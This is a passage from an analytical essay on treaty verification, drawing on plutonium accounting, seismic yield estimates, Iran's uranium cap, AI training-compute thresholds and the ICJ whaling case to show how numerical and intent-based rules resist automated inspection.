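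A rebuttable presumption puts the burden of proof on the party that holds the evidence. The repair-tool firm with 2% attack code could show the sealed inspector its customer contracts and keep everything else private. The EU's AI Act uses such a presumption for models trained with very large amounts of computation. The parties still have to decide whether the presumption stands when they can't agree that the evidence is good enough. Keeping it lets an accuser win by refusing to be convinced, but dropping it lets a state avoid a violation finding by inventing contracts.

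A safe harbour gives honest developers certainty because they can arrange their work to qualify, but it may harm developers who don't qualify. According to a review in Jotwell, the legal scholar Gary Marchant expects privately written technical standards for self-driving cars to protect manufacturers who comply and to help people sue those who don't. A rival state could similarly treat any project outside the harbour as a violation, regardless of the treaty's terms. It would also learn from the referral alone that the laboratory was doing something unusual. The parties could disguise this by having the inspector refer some ordinary projects at random, though this would require more reviews.

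An amendable annex is the only one of the four devices with a built-in way to deal with open texture, because the parties can add cases that nobody foresaw. It works best when one state can't block a change. Under the Montreal Protocol, the parties can vote to tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the vote binds even those who opposed it. In a treaty between two states, neither can outvote the other, so a state that has found a method outside the annex can keep it there by refusing to agree.

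## Numerical thresholds that stand in for qualitative duties

The 1% cut-off in the data-centre clause is an invented example, but negotiators have long used numbers to replace duties that inspectors can't check directly. Parties have argued less about whether a measured figure is within the limit than about how to measure that figure and what to include in it, so reaching a verdict can be harder than comparing two numbers.

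### Eight kilograms of plutonium

States without nuclear weapons that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promise not to divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their plants. Its 2022 safeguards glossary defines diversion as removing material from peaceful activities to make nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown". Inspectors therefore don't have to prove what a state meant to do with missing plutonium, but they still have to detect that it is missing.

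The IAEA's working goal is therefore the timely detection of a missing "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) explain in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* that "timely" means within a month of a sudden diversion, or within a year of the start of a gradual one.

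To check for losses, inspectors start with the amount of plutonium in the plant at the beginning of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what they find at the end. The difference is called "material unaccounted for". It is almost never zero, even when no one has diverted any plutonium, because instruments are imprecise and plutonium powder sticks to the equipment.

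The inspectors need a rule for when a difference is large enough to raise an alarm. The agency's expert advisers recommended at least a 90 to 95% chance of detecting a diversion, with false alarms less than 5% of the time. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the measurement error, and assume that the errors follow a normal distribution. If nothing is missing, the measured difference will exceed 1.645*σ* only 5% of the time, so the alarm goes there. If an amount *L* is missing, the measurements scatter around *L* instead of zero. For 95% of them to lie above the alarm level, *L* must be another 1.645*σ* higher:

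*L* = 1.645*σ* + 1.645*σ* = 3.29*σ*

To detect a loss of 8 kg, the standard deviation can be no more than 8/3.29, or about 2.4 kg.

That is achievable in a small plant but not in a large one. The Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan was designed to extract about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from spent reactor fuel. With a measurement error of 1%, *σ* is 80 kg, and the smallest loss that can be detected to the required standard is 3.29 × 80, or about 263 kg, which is 33 significant quantities. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman 2005) reports a 1990 estimate of 246 kg by Marvin Miller of MIT, which implies a slightly lower throughput. The table shows how such a plant's annual test would respond to other losses.

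| Plutonium actually missing | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 8 kg | 6% |
| 80 kg | 26% |
| 132 kg | 50% |
| 263 kg | 95% |

The test barely distinguishes a plant that has lost a bomb's worth of plutonium from one that has lost nothing. A programmer who ignored the statistics and encoded the rule as "report a violation if more than 8 kg is unaccounted for" would do worse, because the program would report a violation at an honest plant in 46% of years. Lowering the alarm level until the test detected an 8 kg loss 95% of the time would produce a false alarm in 94% of years. Kuperman and colleagues add that operators who hear too many false alarms may start to ignore them or switch the system off.

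In theory, measuring more often makes smaller losses detectable. The plant would process about 154 kg in a week, so a 1% error would be 1.5 kg and the detectable loss about 5 kg. But a physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week. Weekly tests with a 5% false-alarm rate would also produce two or three false alarms a year, and someone who removed 1 kg each week would stay well below the detectable amount. Inspectors also use seals and cameras, but these can't cover all of the pipes, valves and tanks in a reprocessing plant.

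For a time the IAEA used a relaxed goal, calculated from the 3.29 formula, that reflected what each plant's instruments could detect. For a plant like Rokkasho, the goal was about 30 bombs' worth. Lyman notes that the agency's revised criteria of 1991 no longer mentioned this goal, and suggests that dropping it may have hidden an embarrassing weakness. But the agency has said that the chance of detecting a diversion rises continuously with the amount taken, so safeguards do not stop working below 8 kg. The table shows that the chance does rise this way, but slowly.

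An alarm does not prove diversion either. By 1994 about 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for at a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan. The operator believed it was stuck in the equipment, but its instruments had an uncertainty of about 15%, which left more than 10 kg in doubt. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the equipment open, and the operator refused until a campaign group made the dispute public. The clean-up and new equipment cost $100 million, and in late 1996 the operator announced that the unexplained amount was below 10 kg. In 2005 the operator of the Thorp plant in Britain discovered that solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium had leaked from a broken pipe inside the building. The accounting system gave the first sign of trouble, but only eight months after the leak began. An inspector who could report only pass or fail could not have distinguished either event from theft.

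Cochran and Paine (1995) argued in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* that the 8 kg threshold for plutonium was too high. The Nagasaki bomb used 6.1 kg. They calculated that the same design with 3 kg would still have produced an explosion equal to 1,000 tons of TNT, and that a skilled designer could get the same yield from 1 kg. They also noted that the United States had tested weapons with between 1 and 2 kg of plutonium as early as 1951. They called for the IAEA to cut its figure to 1 kg.

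The agency replied in 1994 that it had reviewed the figure repeatedly and, taking everything into account, including cost, had never found sufficient reason to change it. Its spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the agency had known for some time that its estimates were too high, but that its member states set the benchmarks. He thought lower figures could easily double the $68 million the agency spent on inspections each year. Carson Mark, a former head of weapons design at Los Alamos, defended the higher figure on technical grounds, because it wasn't clear that terrorists could do what expert designers could.

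The IAEA's official figure is still 8 kg. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg, and that halving the IAEA's figure would require inspections about twice as often. The number therefore depends on budgets as well as physics, although its official definition refers only to the material and what might be made from it. An encoding that stored "8" with a comment only about bomb design would omit the budgetary reason for the number.

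Cutting the limit to 1 kg wouldn't improve the measurements at Rokkasho, where the detectable loss would still be 263 kg. It would matter more in smaller plants. In Cochran and Paine's example, 15 kg of plutonium a year gets stuck in a fuel plant's machinery, and the amount is measured to within 10%. After five years the uncertainty is 7.5 kg, close to the present limit. With a limit of 1 kg, the IAEA would have to demand a clean-out within the first year.

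### A limit of 150 kilotons

For most of the 1970s and 1980s, the United States had to judge Soviet compliance with a limit on nuclear tests from thousands of kilometres away, without the access that nuclear accountants have to the plants they check.

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, as a partial substitute for ending them. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Before the Soviets could answer, Henry Kissinger learned that the defence secretary insisted on at least 150 and raised the offer. Seismologists could have monitored any of the three limits, so van der Vink and Paine conclude that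 150 was probably chosen because it interfered least with American weapons work.

Politicians had set verification numbers in this way before. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete test ban, while the United States asked for seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, and neither came from a seismologist.

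The treaty fixed the limit but left each side to estimate the other's yields. Seismologists first measured the magnitude of the shock, *m*, and then calculated the yield, *Y*, from a formula:

*m* = *A* + *B* log<sub>10</sub> *Y* + bias correction

The United States had worked out *A* and *B* mainly from its own tests in Nevada, along with French tests in the Sahara. The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and weakens seismic waves. The rock beneath the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, is cooler, so an explosion of the same size there produces a stronger signal. The bias correction has to allow for this difference.

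Scientists now know the yields of many Soviet tests. The National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) gives these formulas for the two sites:

- Nevada: *m* = 3.87 + 0.86 log<sub>10</sub> *Y*
- East Kazakhstan: *m* = 4.45 + 0.77 log<sub>10</sub> *Y*

By the second formula, a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons has a magnitude of about 6.13. An analyst who put 6.13 into the Nevada formula would get 420 kilotons. Leaving out a bias of *b* multiplies the estimated yield by about 10<sup>*b*/*B*</sup>. With a slope *B* of 0.75, which fits the Kazakh data, leaving out a bias of 0.3 multiplies the estimate by about 2.5, and leaving out 0.4 multiplies it by about 3.4.

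American officials had good reason to expect this error. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. Yet when both sides began observing the treaty in 1976, the Air Force reported Soviet tests well over the limit, and the Carter administration complained privately to Moscow. A scientific panel conceded in 1977 that the estimates needed a bias correction, but recommended only about half of what the data suggested. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) gives the adopted correction as 0.2 and the correction supported by the evidence as 0.4 or more.

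The panel called its choice conservative because it was unlikely to underestimate a Soviet test and so miss a violation. But the missing 0.2 still inflated yield estimates by a factor of about 1.85, so a lawful test of more than about 81 kilotons would tend to look like a violation. More seismic stations would have reduced the random scatter in the estimates but not this error, because every estimate used the same wrong constant.

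In a January 1984 presidential message, the United States Government (1984) said the Soviet Union was "likely to have violated" the yield limit. The charge rested partly on the bias and partly on a misuse of the remaining uncertainty. Seismologists said their estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defence officials told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300, as though the Soviets could count on the error helping them. Van der Vink and Paine estimated a chance of under one in 40 that a 300-kiloton test would measure 150 or less, and the error was just as likely to make such a test look like 600.

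In 1988 the director of the US arms control agency testified that the United States couldn't verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, adding "that is why we say" violations were likely. He was treating the lack of proof that the Soviets were complying as evidence that they weren't. The treaty's limit was still 150 kilotons, but he had in effect added a duty to keep tests measurable. By 1990 the government wrote only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the threshold.

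Some Soviet tests still exceed the 150-kiloton limit in the corrected estimates. Using a bias of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh found that five large explosions averaged about 175 kilotons. They thought the tests might have been slightly too large, or the bias or local rock might account for the excess. The treaty also allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, which officials nicknamed the "whoops" clause. Van der Vink and Paine regard all the tests as consistent with the scatter expected under the limit. Both accounts come from critics of the official position, but later geological measurements support their main point about the bias.

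The treaty's remedy was for both states to exchange the yields of past tests after ratifying it, so that each could calibrate its formula for the other's sites. The United States put off ratification, partly because senators doubted that it could measure Soviet tests accurately, and the exchange didn't take place until 1988. That year, Soviet scientists also came to Nevada to watch Americans measure an American test with a cable buried near the bomb, a method that the Reagan administration preferred to seismology. The cable measurements put the yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent American violation, while Soviet seismologists estimated 140. The State Department declared that the test complied with the treaty.

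An AI inspector told to "report any test above 150 kilotons" would have needed one government's formula or the other's. The United States kept the values of *A* and *B* in its formula secret, so the Soviet Union could not check the calculation behind the accusation. Two parties that agree on a limit therefore also need to agree, before they run the inspector, on the calibration and on how to correct it when new data arrive.

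### Iran's 300 kilograms

Some disputes over numerical thresholds are about what to count, not whether the formula is right. Under the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers, the IAEA could weigh most of the material in question, but the parties disagreed about which material counted toward the limit.

The 2015 nuclear deal was meant to keep Iran at least a year away from producing enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. That time depends on how many centrifuges Iran has, how well they work and how much enriched uranium is already available to feed them, so the negotiators set limits on each. They capped Iran's stockpile at 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the compound used in centrifuges, enriched to no more than 3.67% uranium-235, or the equivalent in other chemical forms.

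The words "or the equivalent" require a conversion. Uranium makes up about 67.6% of the compound's mass, so the limit is 202.8 kg of uranium, of which about 7.4 kg is uranium-235. The deal therefore limited what Iran could own openly to about a tenth of the IAEA's significant quantity for low-enriched uranium. That quantity, 75 kg of uranium-235, is a guide to what inspectors should detect.

Other exclusions were harder to calculate. The text left out some fuel for research and power reactors, because a state can't easily feed a finished fuel assembly into centrifuges. It also set up a Joint Commission of the parties to deal with questions about implementation, normally in confidence. In September 2016 the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, reported that the commission had let Iran leave out low-enriched uranium in solid, liquid and sludge waste,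 and uranium enriched to nearly 20% that remained as contamination in laboratory equipment, the latter on the ground that nobody could recover it.

The institute, led by the physicist David Albright, called these exemptions secret loopholes and argued that outsiders couldn't calculate how much usable uranium Iran had without knowing the excluded amounts. The American government denied that the commission had loosened the deal. The parties published the decisions in December 2016. In January 2017 the commission made a similar decision about uranium left in the pipes of a plant at Isfahan. The IAEA's next report listed Iran's stockpile as about 102 kg of uranium, roughly half the limit.

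Leaving such material out arguably served the purpose of the limit better than including it. If a state would need months of conspicuous chemical work to extract a few kilograms from sludge, counting the sludge would exaggerate how quickly it could make a bomb. The idea also predates its use for Iran, since the IAEA's own rules allow it to end safeguards on nuclear material that has become "practicably irrecoverable".

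"Recoverable" is a vague term in what looks like a bright-line rule. Whether someone can recover uranium depends on the money, time and equipment available, and a state preparing to build a bomb will commit more of each than a commercial company would. Concentration matters too, because a kilogram of uranium enriched to 20% contains over five times as much uranium-235 as a kilogram at 3.67% and needs much less further work to reach weapons grade. An encoding that only adds up kilograms would miss this difference.

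An AI inspector could apply the exemptions if it were given a list of containers to ignore. If it had only the public text of the deal, it might have reported a violation where the parties had already agreed there was none. With the commission's decisions as well, it could have reported that Iran was within the limit, but an outside observer comparing that verdict with the deal's text would not have known why. Publishing the exemptions fixes this but reveals some of what the inspected state has.

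The United States left the deal in 2018, and on 1 July 2019 the IAEA verified that Iran had a stockpile of 205 kg of uranium, a little over 2 kg above the 202.8 kg cap. Iran didn't dispute the figure. It argued that the deal entitled it to suspend its commitments because other parties had broken theirs, which European governments rejected. The inspectors' measurement could not settle whether Iran was still bound by the cap.

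### Training compute

Plutonium and uranium are ingredients of a bomb, but laws and proposals on AI use a less direct measure, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs while training a model. This number is called training compute and is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. More training compute generally produces a more capable model, and developers can estimate the total before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

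For the most common kind of language model, the usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters (essentially the model's weights) and *D* is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, and about twice as much work again to adjust the parameters afterwards. That makes 2 + 4 = 6 operations.

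The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model can qualify by having capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that it has them if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters would use 9.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP if trained on 16 trillion tokens and 1.02 × 10<sup>25</sup> if trained on 17 trillion. Only the longer training run triggers the presumption, although the extra trillion tokens would hardly change what the model can do.

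*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* proposes a much stricter scheme. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, wrote it to illustrate how they might do so. The treaty's central duty is not to develop artificial superintelligence, which it defines as an AI with such superhuman abilities that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test whether a finished system meets that definition, and the treaty aims to stop anyone from building one. The draft therefore bans any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Developers would have to report runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP beforehand to a new international agency,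 which could refuse them.

Applying the formula to three models that their developers have described publicly shows how far apart the two lines are.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | EU presumption | MIRI draft, if applied to a new run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (Meta, 2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Does not apply | Allowed with approval |
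| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Does not apply | Banned |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Applies | Banned |

The DeepSeek model shows why *N* needs a definition. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and the smaller figure gives the right estimate of training compute. A program that used the larger one would get 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> and wrongly place the model above the EU's threshold. But a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> would have missed a model that arguably had the capabilities it was meant to identify, since DeepSeek reported results comparable with those of leading American models at the time.

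*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* shows that even a simple count of computing operations needs careful drafting. Newer chips can train models with shorter, less precise numbers, so a developer might claim that each operation should count for less. The draft rules this out by counting either the operations performed or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. But its limits apply to each training run, and its definition of a run leaves unclear whether a developer who stops at 9 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, saves the model and resumes the next day has done one run or two. An inspector would need a rule for adding such sessions together.

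The draft's numbers also have to fit one another. It requires international monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together have a rated speed of about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. At full speed, a cluster of exactly that size would reach the reporting level of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about a week, the ban on further training at 10<sup>23</sup> in ten weeks, and the main limit of 10<sup>24</sup> in two years. Real training usually runs at less than half the rated speed, so reaching 10<sup>23</sup> might take six months. The draft forbids using small clusters this way, but nobody would monitor them continuously. MIRI says its numbers are guesses that need further study.

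The draft differs most from the EU's law in the consequence of crossing the threshold. The EU's presumption is rebuttable, so a company can argue that its model lacks the presumed capabilities. Under the draft, any unauthorised development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The threshold is thus a proxy for the developer's purpose as well as for the danger, and the clause makes no exception for a developer who can prove a different purpose. A hospital group that trained a medical model with 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, without first obtaining one of the draft's exemptions for medical technology, would be treated as having that aim. The draft also permits states to sabotage or attack AI facilities, as a last resort, on credible evidence of a forbidden project. A dispute over how to count operations could therefore become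 very serious, as the dispute over seismic formulas could have.

Daley thinks monitoring training compute is defensible for now, because a large run needs many chips and a lot of electricity and leaves evidence before the model is finished. He does not expect compute to remain a good proxy for capability. Developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, after three years a run of 1.25 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP would match an earlier run of 10<sup>24</sup>. Developers can also make a finished model more capable without any more training by letting it compute for longer on each problem. A developer might also divide a run among companies in several countries, each staying below the limit.

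MIRI's draft addresses the first problem by restricting research that would make AI development more efficient. Without this restriction, the compute limit would weaken every year, but the restriction brings back the kind of judgement that the number was supposed to replace. Somebody has to decide whether a paper on data compression "would improve model capabilities", and the draft gives this job to a division of the new agency. The draft's definition of restricted methods excludes those that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting. The invented data-centre clause had the same gap because it defined "develop" as changing a model's weights. The agency could also lower the compute limits as methods improve. In an emergency, its director could lower them alone for up to thirty days.

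Daley would use the threshold mainly to trigger a declaration, so that neither rival is taken by surprise. A threshold set too low then does less harm than it would under a ban, because a harmless project has to file a report and accept monitoring but does not have to stop. If the threshold is too high or out of date, the other side gets no warning, which is also true under a ban. The case for a declaration threshold is therefore strongest when the parties suspect they have set it too low.

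Existing law mostly uses thresholds to impose duties on developers, and none of the measures described here banned a model for exceeding one. The EU AI Act's duties for the largest models began to apply in August 2025, with the European Commission's enforcement powers scheduled to start in August 2026. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and requires their developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents. A US federal reporting requirement with the same threshold ended in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

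The Act also allows the Commission to change the threshold as technology improves, and to designate a model below it as a systemic risk based on factors such as the quality of its training data and its number of users. The Act defines the relevant capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so a fixed threshold will become outdated as those models improve. An inspector that checked only the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold would apply the presumption correctly but miss any model the Commission had designated on other grounds.

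## Violations that depend on intent

An inspector can measure whether a training run has crossed a compute threshold, but many agreements forbid conduct only when someone does it for a particular reason. Drafters can tie a ban to intent, purpose, design or effect, and the choice changes who violates it. Intent is what a person wants or knows when acting. Purpose is what an activity is for, which an organisation can write into its plans even if its staff hope for something else. Design is the properties that developers chose to give a thing, and effect is what happens as a result.

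Suppose a ministry pays a laboratory to build a model that finds flaws in power-station software so that engineers can repair them. The laboratory's director privately hopes the army will use the model. The model writes working attacks to prove that each flaw is real, but the laboratory gives it no way to reach a live power station. Two years later, the army connects the model to one and blacks out a foreign city.

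| The treaty forbids building a model... | Deciding fact | Did the laboratory's work break the treaty? |
|---|---|---|
| "with intent to attack" | What the director hoped | Yes, if the director's wishes count as the state's |
| "for the purpose of attack" | What the ministry commissioned | No |
| "designed for attack" | What features the laboratory built in | Arguable, since the model writes attacks but can't deliver them |
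| "that causes a blackout abroad" | What happened | Yes, but nobody could know for two years |

A state can usually violate international law without intending to. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches an obligation. Its state of mind matters only if the obligation itself refers to one. A state that exceeds a cap on its uranium stockpile through a clerical error has therefore violated the cap, even though the excess was unintended. Inspectors have an easier job when a rule doesn't depend on purpose, but drafters can't always leave purpose out. The chemical and biological weapons treaties, for instance, ban materials according to their purpose, through a clause known as the general purpose criterion.

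### Whales killed for science

The 1946 whaling convention has a similar clause, which a court has had to apply. In 1982 the commission of member states set the limit for commercial catches at zero. Japan objected, then withdrew its objection in 1986. But Article VIII of the convention lets a government license its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", on whatever conditions it "thinks fit", and exempts that killing from the convention's other rules. In the first season after the ban took effect for Japan, the country began a research programme called JARPA, which killed more than 6,700 Antarctic minke whales in 18 years. A larger programme, JARPA II, followed in 2005. Japan sold the meat, which the convention allows.

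Australia sued Japan in 2010, calling Japan's whaling research a guise for commercial whaling. Japan argued that the state issuing a permit was best placed to judge whether a programme was scientific. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice replied that this judgment "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". Australia wanted the court to require clear and achievable questions, peer review, no harm to whale stocks, and no killing where other methods would work. The judges thought these criteria described good science, not what the treaty's words meant, and they declined to define "scientific research".

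The judges asked whether JARPA II involved scientific research and, if so, whether its design and implementation were "reasonable in relation to achieving its stated objectives". An official's wish to keep the whaling fleet in work would not make the programme unlawful, but it could not justify killing more whales than the research needed. The judges looked at how Japan had chosen lethal methods and sample sizes, how many whales it killed, how the catch compared with the target, and the programme's duration, publications and cooperation with other scientists.

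Australia also relied on resolutions of the whaling commission that discouraged lethal research. Later agreement between the parties can help establish what a treaty means, but many of these resolutions had passed without Japan's support, so the Court refused to treat them as agreed interpretation. The resolutions that all parties had accepted only asked governments to consider whether nonlethal methods would work. A drafting team that encoded every resolution as a rule would have held Japan to terms it had not accepted.

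But Japan had a duty to cooperate with the commission, which meant giving these requests proper attention. One judge asked what study Japan had made of non-lethal methods before setting its targets. Japan pointed to a one-page summary of a disagreement among scientists in 1997 and to a 2007 paper about the earlier programme. The paper called lethal methods "more desirable" because they could recover the cost of research. The Court accepted that some killing was necessary because researchers cannot examine a live whale's stomach contents, but it found no evidence that Japan had considered killing fewer whales and making more use of non-lethal methods.

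The sample sizes were the most damaging evidence. Scientists looking for a steady trend need a larger sample if the trend is slight or the study is short. If they take equal samples every year, the number of animals needed each year is roughly proportional to

1 / (*d*<sup>2</sup> × *T*<sup>3</sup>)

where *d* is the yearly change they want to detect and *T* is the number of years. Doubling the length of the study therefore cuts the yearly sample to about an eighth. Japan's own calculations for detecting a fall in the pregnancy rate of minke whales, starting from 90%, show the same pattern.

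| Yearly fall to detect | Whales needed each year, 6-year study | Whales needed each year, 12-year study |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,617 | 213 |
| 1.5% | 663 | 87 |
| 2% | 348 | 45 |

Nobody disputed the arithmetic, but Japan's research plan hardly explained why it had picked one row or column over another, and the choices consistently led to a total of about 850 minke whales. Japan used a six-year period for minke whales and a twelve-year period for fin and humpback whales, although it justified the large minke sample by the need to study competition among the three species. It gave the Court more than one reason for the six years, and its own expert witness called the period "arbitrary". The plan also stated that detecting a change in the age at which fin and humpback whales mature would take at least 131 of each species a year, but Japan set the target at 50.

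| Species | Yearly target, end of JARPA | Yearly target, JARPA II | Actual catch, JARPA II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic minke | 400, plus or minus 10% | 850, plus or minus 10% | 853 in the first season, about 450 a year on average, 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin | None | 50, after a two-year trial | 18 in the first seven seasons |
| Humpback | None | 50, after a two-year trial | None |

Japan blamed the low minke catches on sabotage by protesters and a fire on its main ship. That ship couldn't haul larger fin whales aboard, and Japan had spared the humpbacks at the request of the commission's chair. Japan also argued that smaller catches could still produce useful results over a longer period or with less precision. The judges took this argument as a further reason to doubt that the research had ever needed 850 minke whales. By twelve votes to four, they ruled that the permits were not "for purposes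 of scientific research" and ordered Japan to revoke them.

The judges found that JARPA II broke the ban on commercial whaling without deciding whether the programme was commercial. They read the ban as covering all whaling except research under Article VIII and subsistence hunting by aboriginal peoples, so a programme that failed the research test broke the ban whatever its real motive. The hypothetical data-centre clause instead allows all development except work "intended for offensive cyber operations", so an inspector who rejected a laboratory's explanation would still have to show that the purpose was offensive.

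The International Court of Justice's summary of the separate opinions gives the dissenters' objections. Judge Abraham argued that "for purposes of" requires a court to examine the state's aims, and that doubts about a programme's design were not enough. Judge Owada would have presumed good faith and made Australia prove otherwise. Judge Yusuf thought the ruling amounted to an implicit finding of bad faith, and Judge Bennouna objected that several of the rules Japan had supposedly broken applied only to commercial whaling. Judge Xue voted with the majority but thought most of the flaws were technical and didn't by themselves make the research commercial. Her point matters for inspectors because a test based on a programme's design catches incompetent scientists as well as dishonest ones.

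Gogarty and Lawrence (2017), in *The ICJ Whaling Case*, call the test circular. The Court asked whether the killing served scientific research without defining scientific research, and it measured the programme against aims Japan had chosen. They argue that under this test a government could announce a study of how eating whale meat affects public health, and killing whales would be a reasonable way to carry it out. The judges noted that JARPA II's aims fell within categories in the commission's guidelines, but one of those categories is broad enough to cover hypotheses unrelated to managing marine life, so requiring aims to fit the categories might not rule out the whale-meat study.

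Gogarty and Lawrence's complaint that nobody can apply the test until a programme has run for years is less convincing. The target of 50 where Japan's own figures required 131, the mismatched study periods and the missing work on alternatives were all apparent from the 2005 plan, before JARPA II had killed a whale. Nick Gales, a scientist who testified for Australia, defends the test in the Australian Antarctic Division's *The laws of whaling* because it let the judges avoid taking sides on scientific opinion or policy. An inspector could also use it without taking sides, provided the treaty limits which aims a party may declare.

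### Missiles "designed to be capable"

Drafters can also define an object by its purpose. The National Interest's *What Caused the International Impasse Over Iran's Missile Program?* compares two Security Council resolutions. Under Resolution 1929 of 2010, Iran "shall not" undertake activity related to ballistic missiles "capable of delivering nuclear weapons". Resolution 2231, which accompanied the 2015 nuclear deal, only called upon Iran to refrain, and only from activity related to missiles "designed to be capable" of delivering nuclear weapons.

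UN Security Council Resolution 2231 called on Iran not to work on ballistic missiles "designed to be capable of delivering nuclear weapons". An inspector can measure a missile's capability, but "designed to be" also requires establishing what its engineers intended. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, applies its strictest controls to missiles that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km. Governments often use those figures to judge whether a missile could carry a nuclear warhead, but the figures don't show what it was designed for. According to the Wisconsin Project's *What the Iran Deal Says (and Doesn't Say) about Iran's Ballistic Missiles*, Iran's foreign minister told parliament that this provision was "not related to us at all", because Iran designed none of its missiles for nuclear weapons.

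According to the encyclopedia article *United Nations Security Council Resolution 2231*, the United States, Britain, France and Germany protested in March 2016 that missiles Iran had tested were "inherently capable" of carrying nuclear weapons. The United States later told the Security Council that Iran's space rockets used technology "virtually identical" to that of nuclear-capable missiles, as quoted by Crisis Group. Both complaints fit the 2010 wording better. They arguably fit the new wording too, since an engineer who chooses a heavy payload and a long range has designed the missile to have that capability, whatever warhead the army plans to fit. Iran could answer that on this reading the extra words, "designed to be", add almost nothing. Measuring a missile cannot resolve this ambiguity.

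Engineering records would be better evidence of design. In 2011 the IAEA described documents about fitting a new payload, which it thought was probably nuclear, into the nose of Iran's Shahab-3 missile. Iran called the documents forgeries. But even proof of design would not have justified a verdict of "violation" under Resolution 2231, because, as the Arms Control Association points out, the resolution contained no binding ban on missile tests. Encoding "called upon" as "shall not" would have turned a request into a prohibition. The request expired in October 2023. In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany used the nuclear deal's "snapback" procedure to restore the 2010 resolution, though Iran, Russia and China deny that it is in force.

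### Parts "specially designed" for a controlled product

American export regulations go further towards replacing purpose with facts an official can check. They list products that may need an export licence, and many entries also cover parts "specially designed" for those products. Since October 2013, the regulations have defined "specially designed" in two steps, which exporters call "catch and release".

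The first step catches an item if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance described in the list. It also catches any part, component, accessory, attachment or software for use in or with a listed product. This latter test is deliberately broad and alone would cover the screws in a fighter jet. The second step releases a part or software that meets any one of six conditions, shown here in simplified form.

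| Release condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The government has already classified the item outside the "specially designed" controls | An official decision |
| It is a basic item such as a screw, washer, spring or wire | The item itself |
| It matches a part already produced for an uncontrolled or lightly controlled product | A comparison of function, performance, form and fit |
| Its developer expected it to go into both controlled products and uncontrolled or lightly controlled ones | Documents from the time of development |
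| Its developer had no particular product or type of product in mind | Documents from the time of development |
| Its developer expected it to go only into uncontrolled products, or into a mixture of these and lightly controlled ones | Documents from the time of development |

Software could check most of the first three conditions. For example, a bracket made for a military transport aircraft is released if a civil airliner already uses an equivalent one, even if the bracket's designer thought only of the military aircraft. The last three conditions depend on the developer's state of mind, but the regulations limit how an exporter can prove it. Contracts, marketing plans, patent applications and early design papers count if they date from the time of development. An exporter without such papers can't use these conditions, so an explanation invented after an official starts asking questions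 doesn't count. That rule would have helped with Japan's changing reasons for its six-year period. A firm can also use it to decide what to record when a project starts.

### Inferring intent from objective signs

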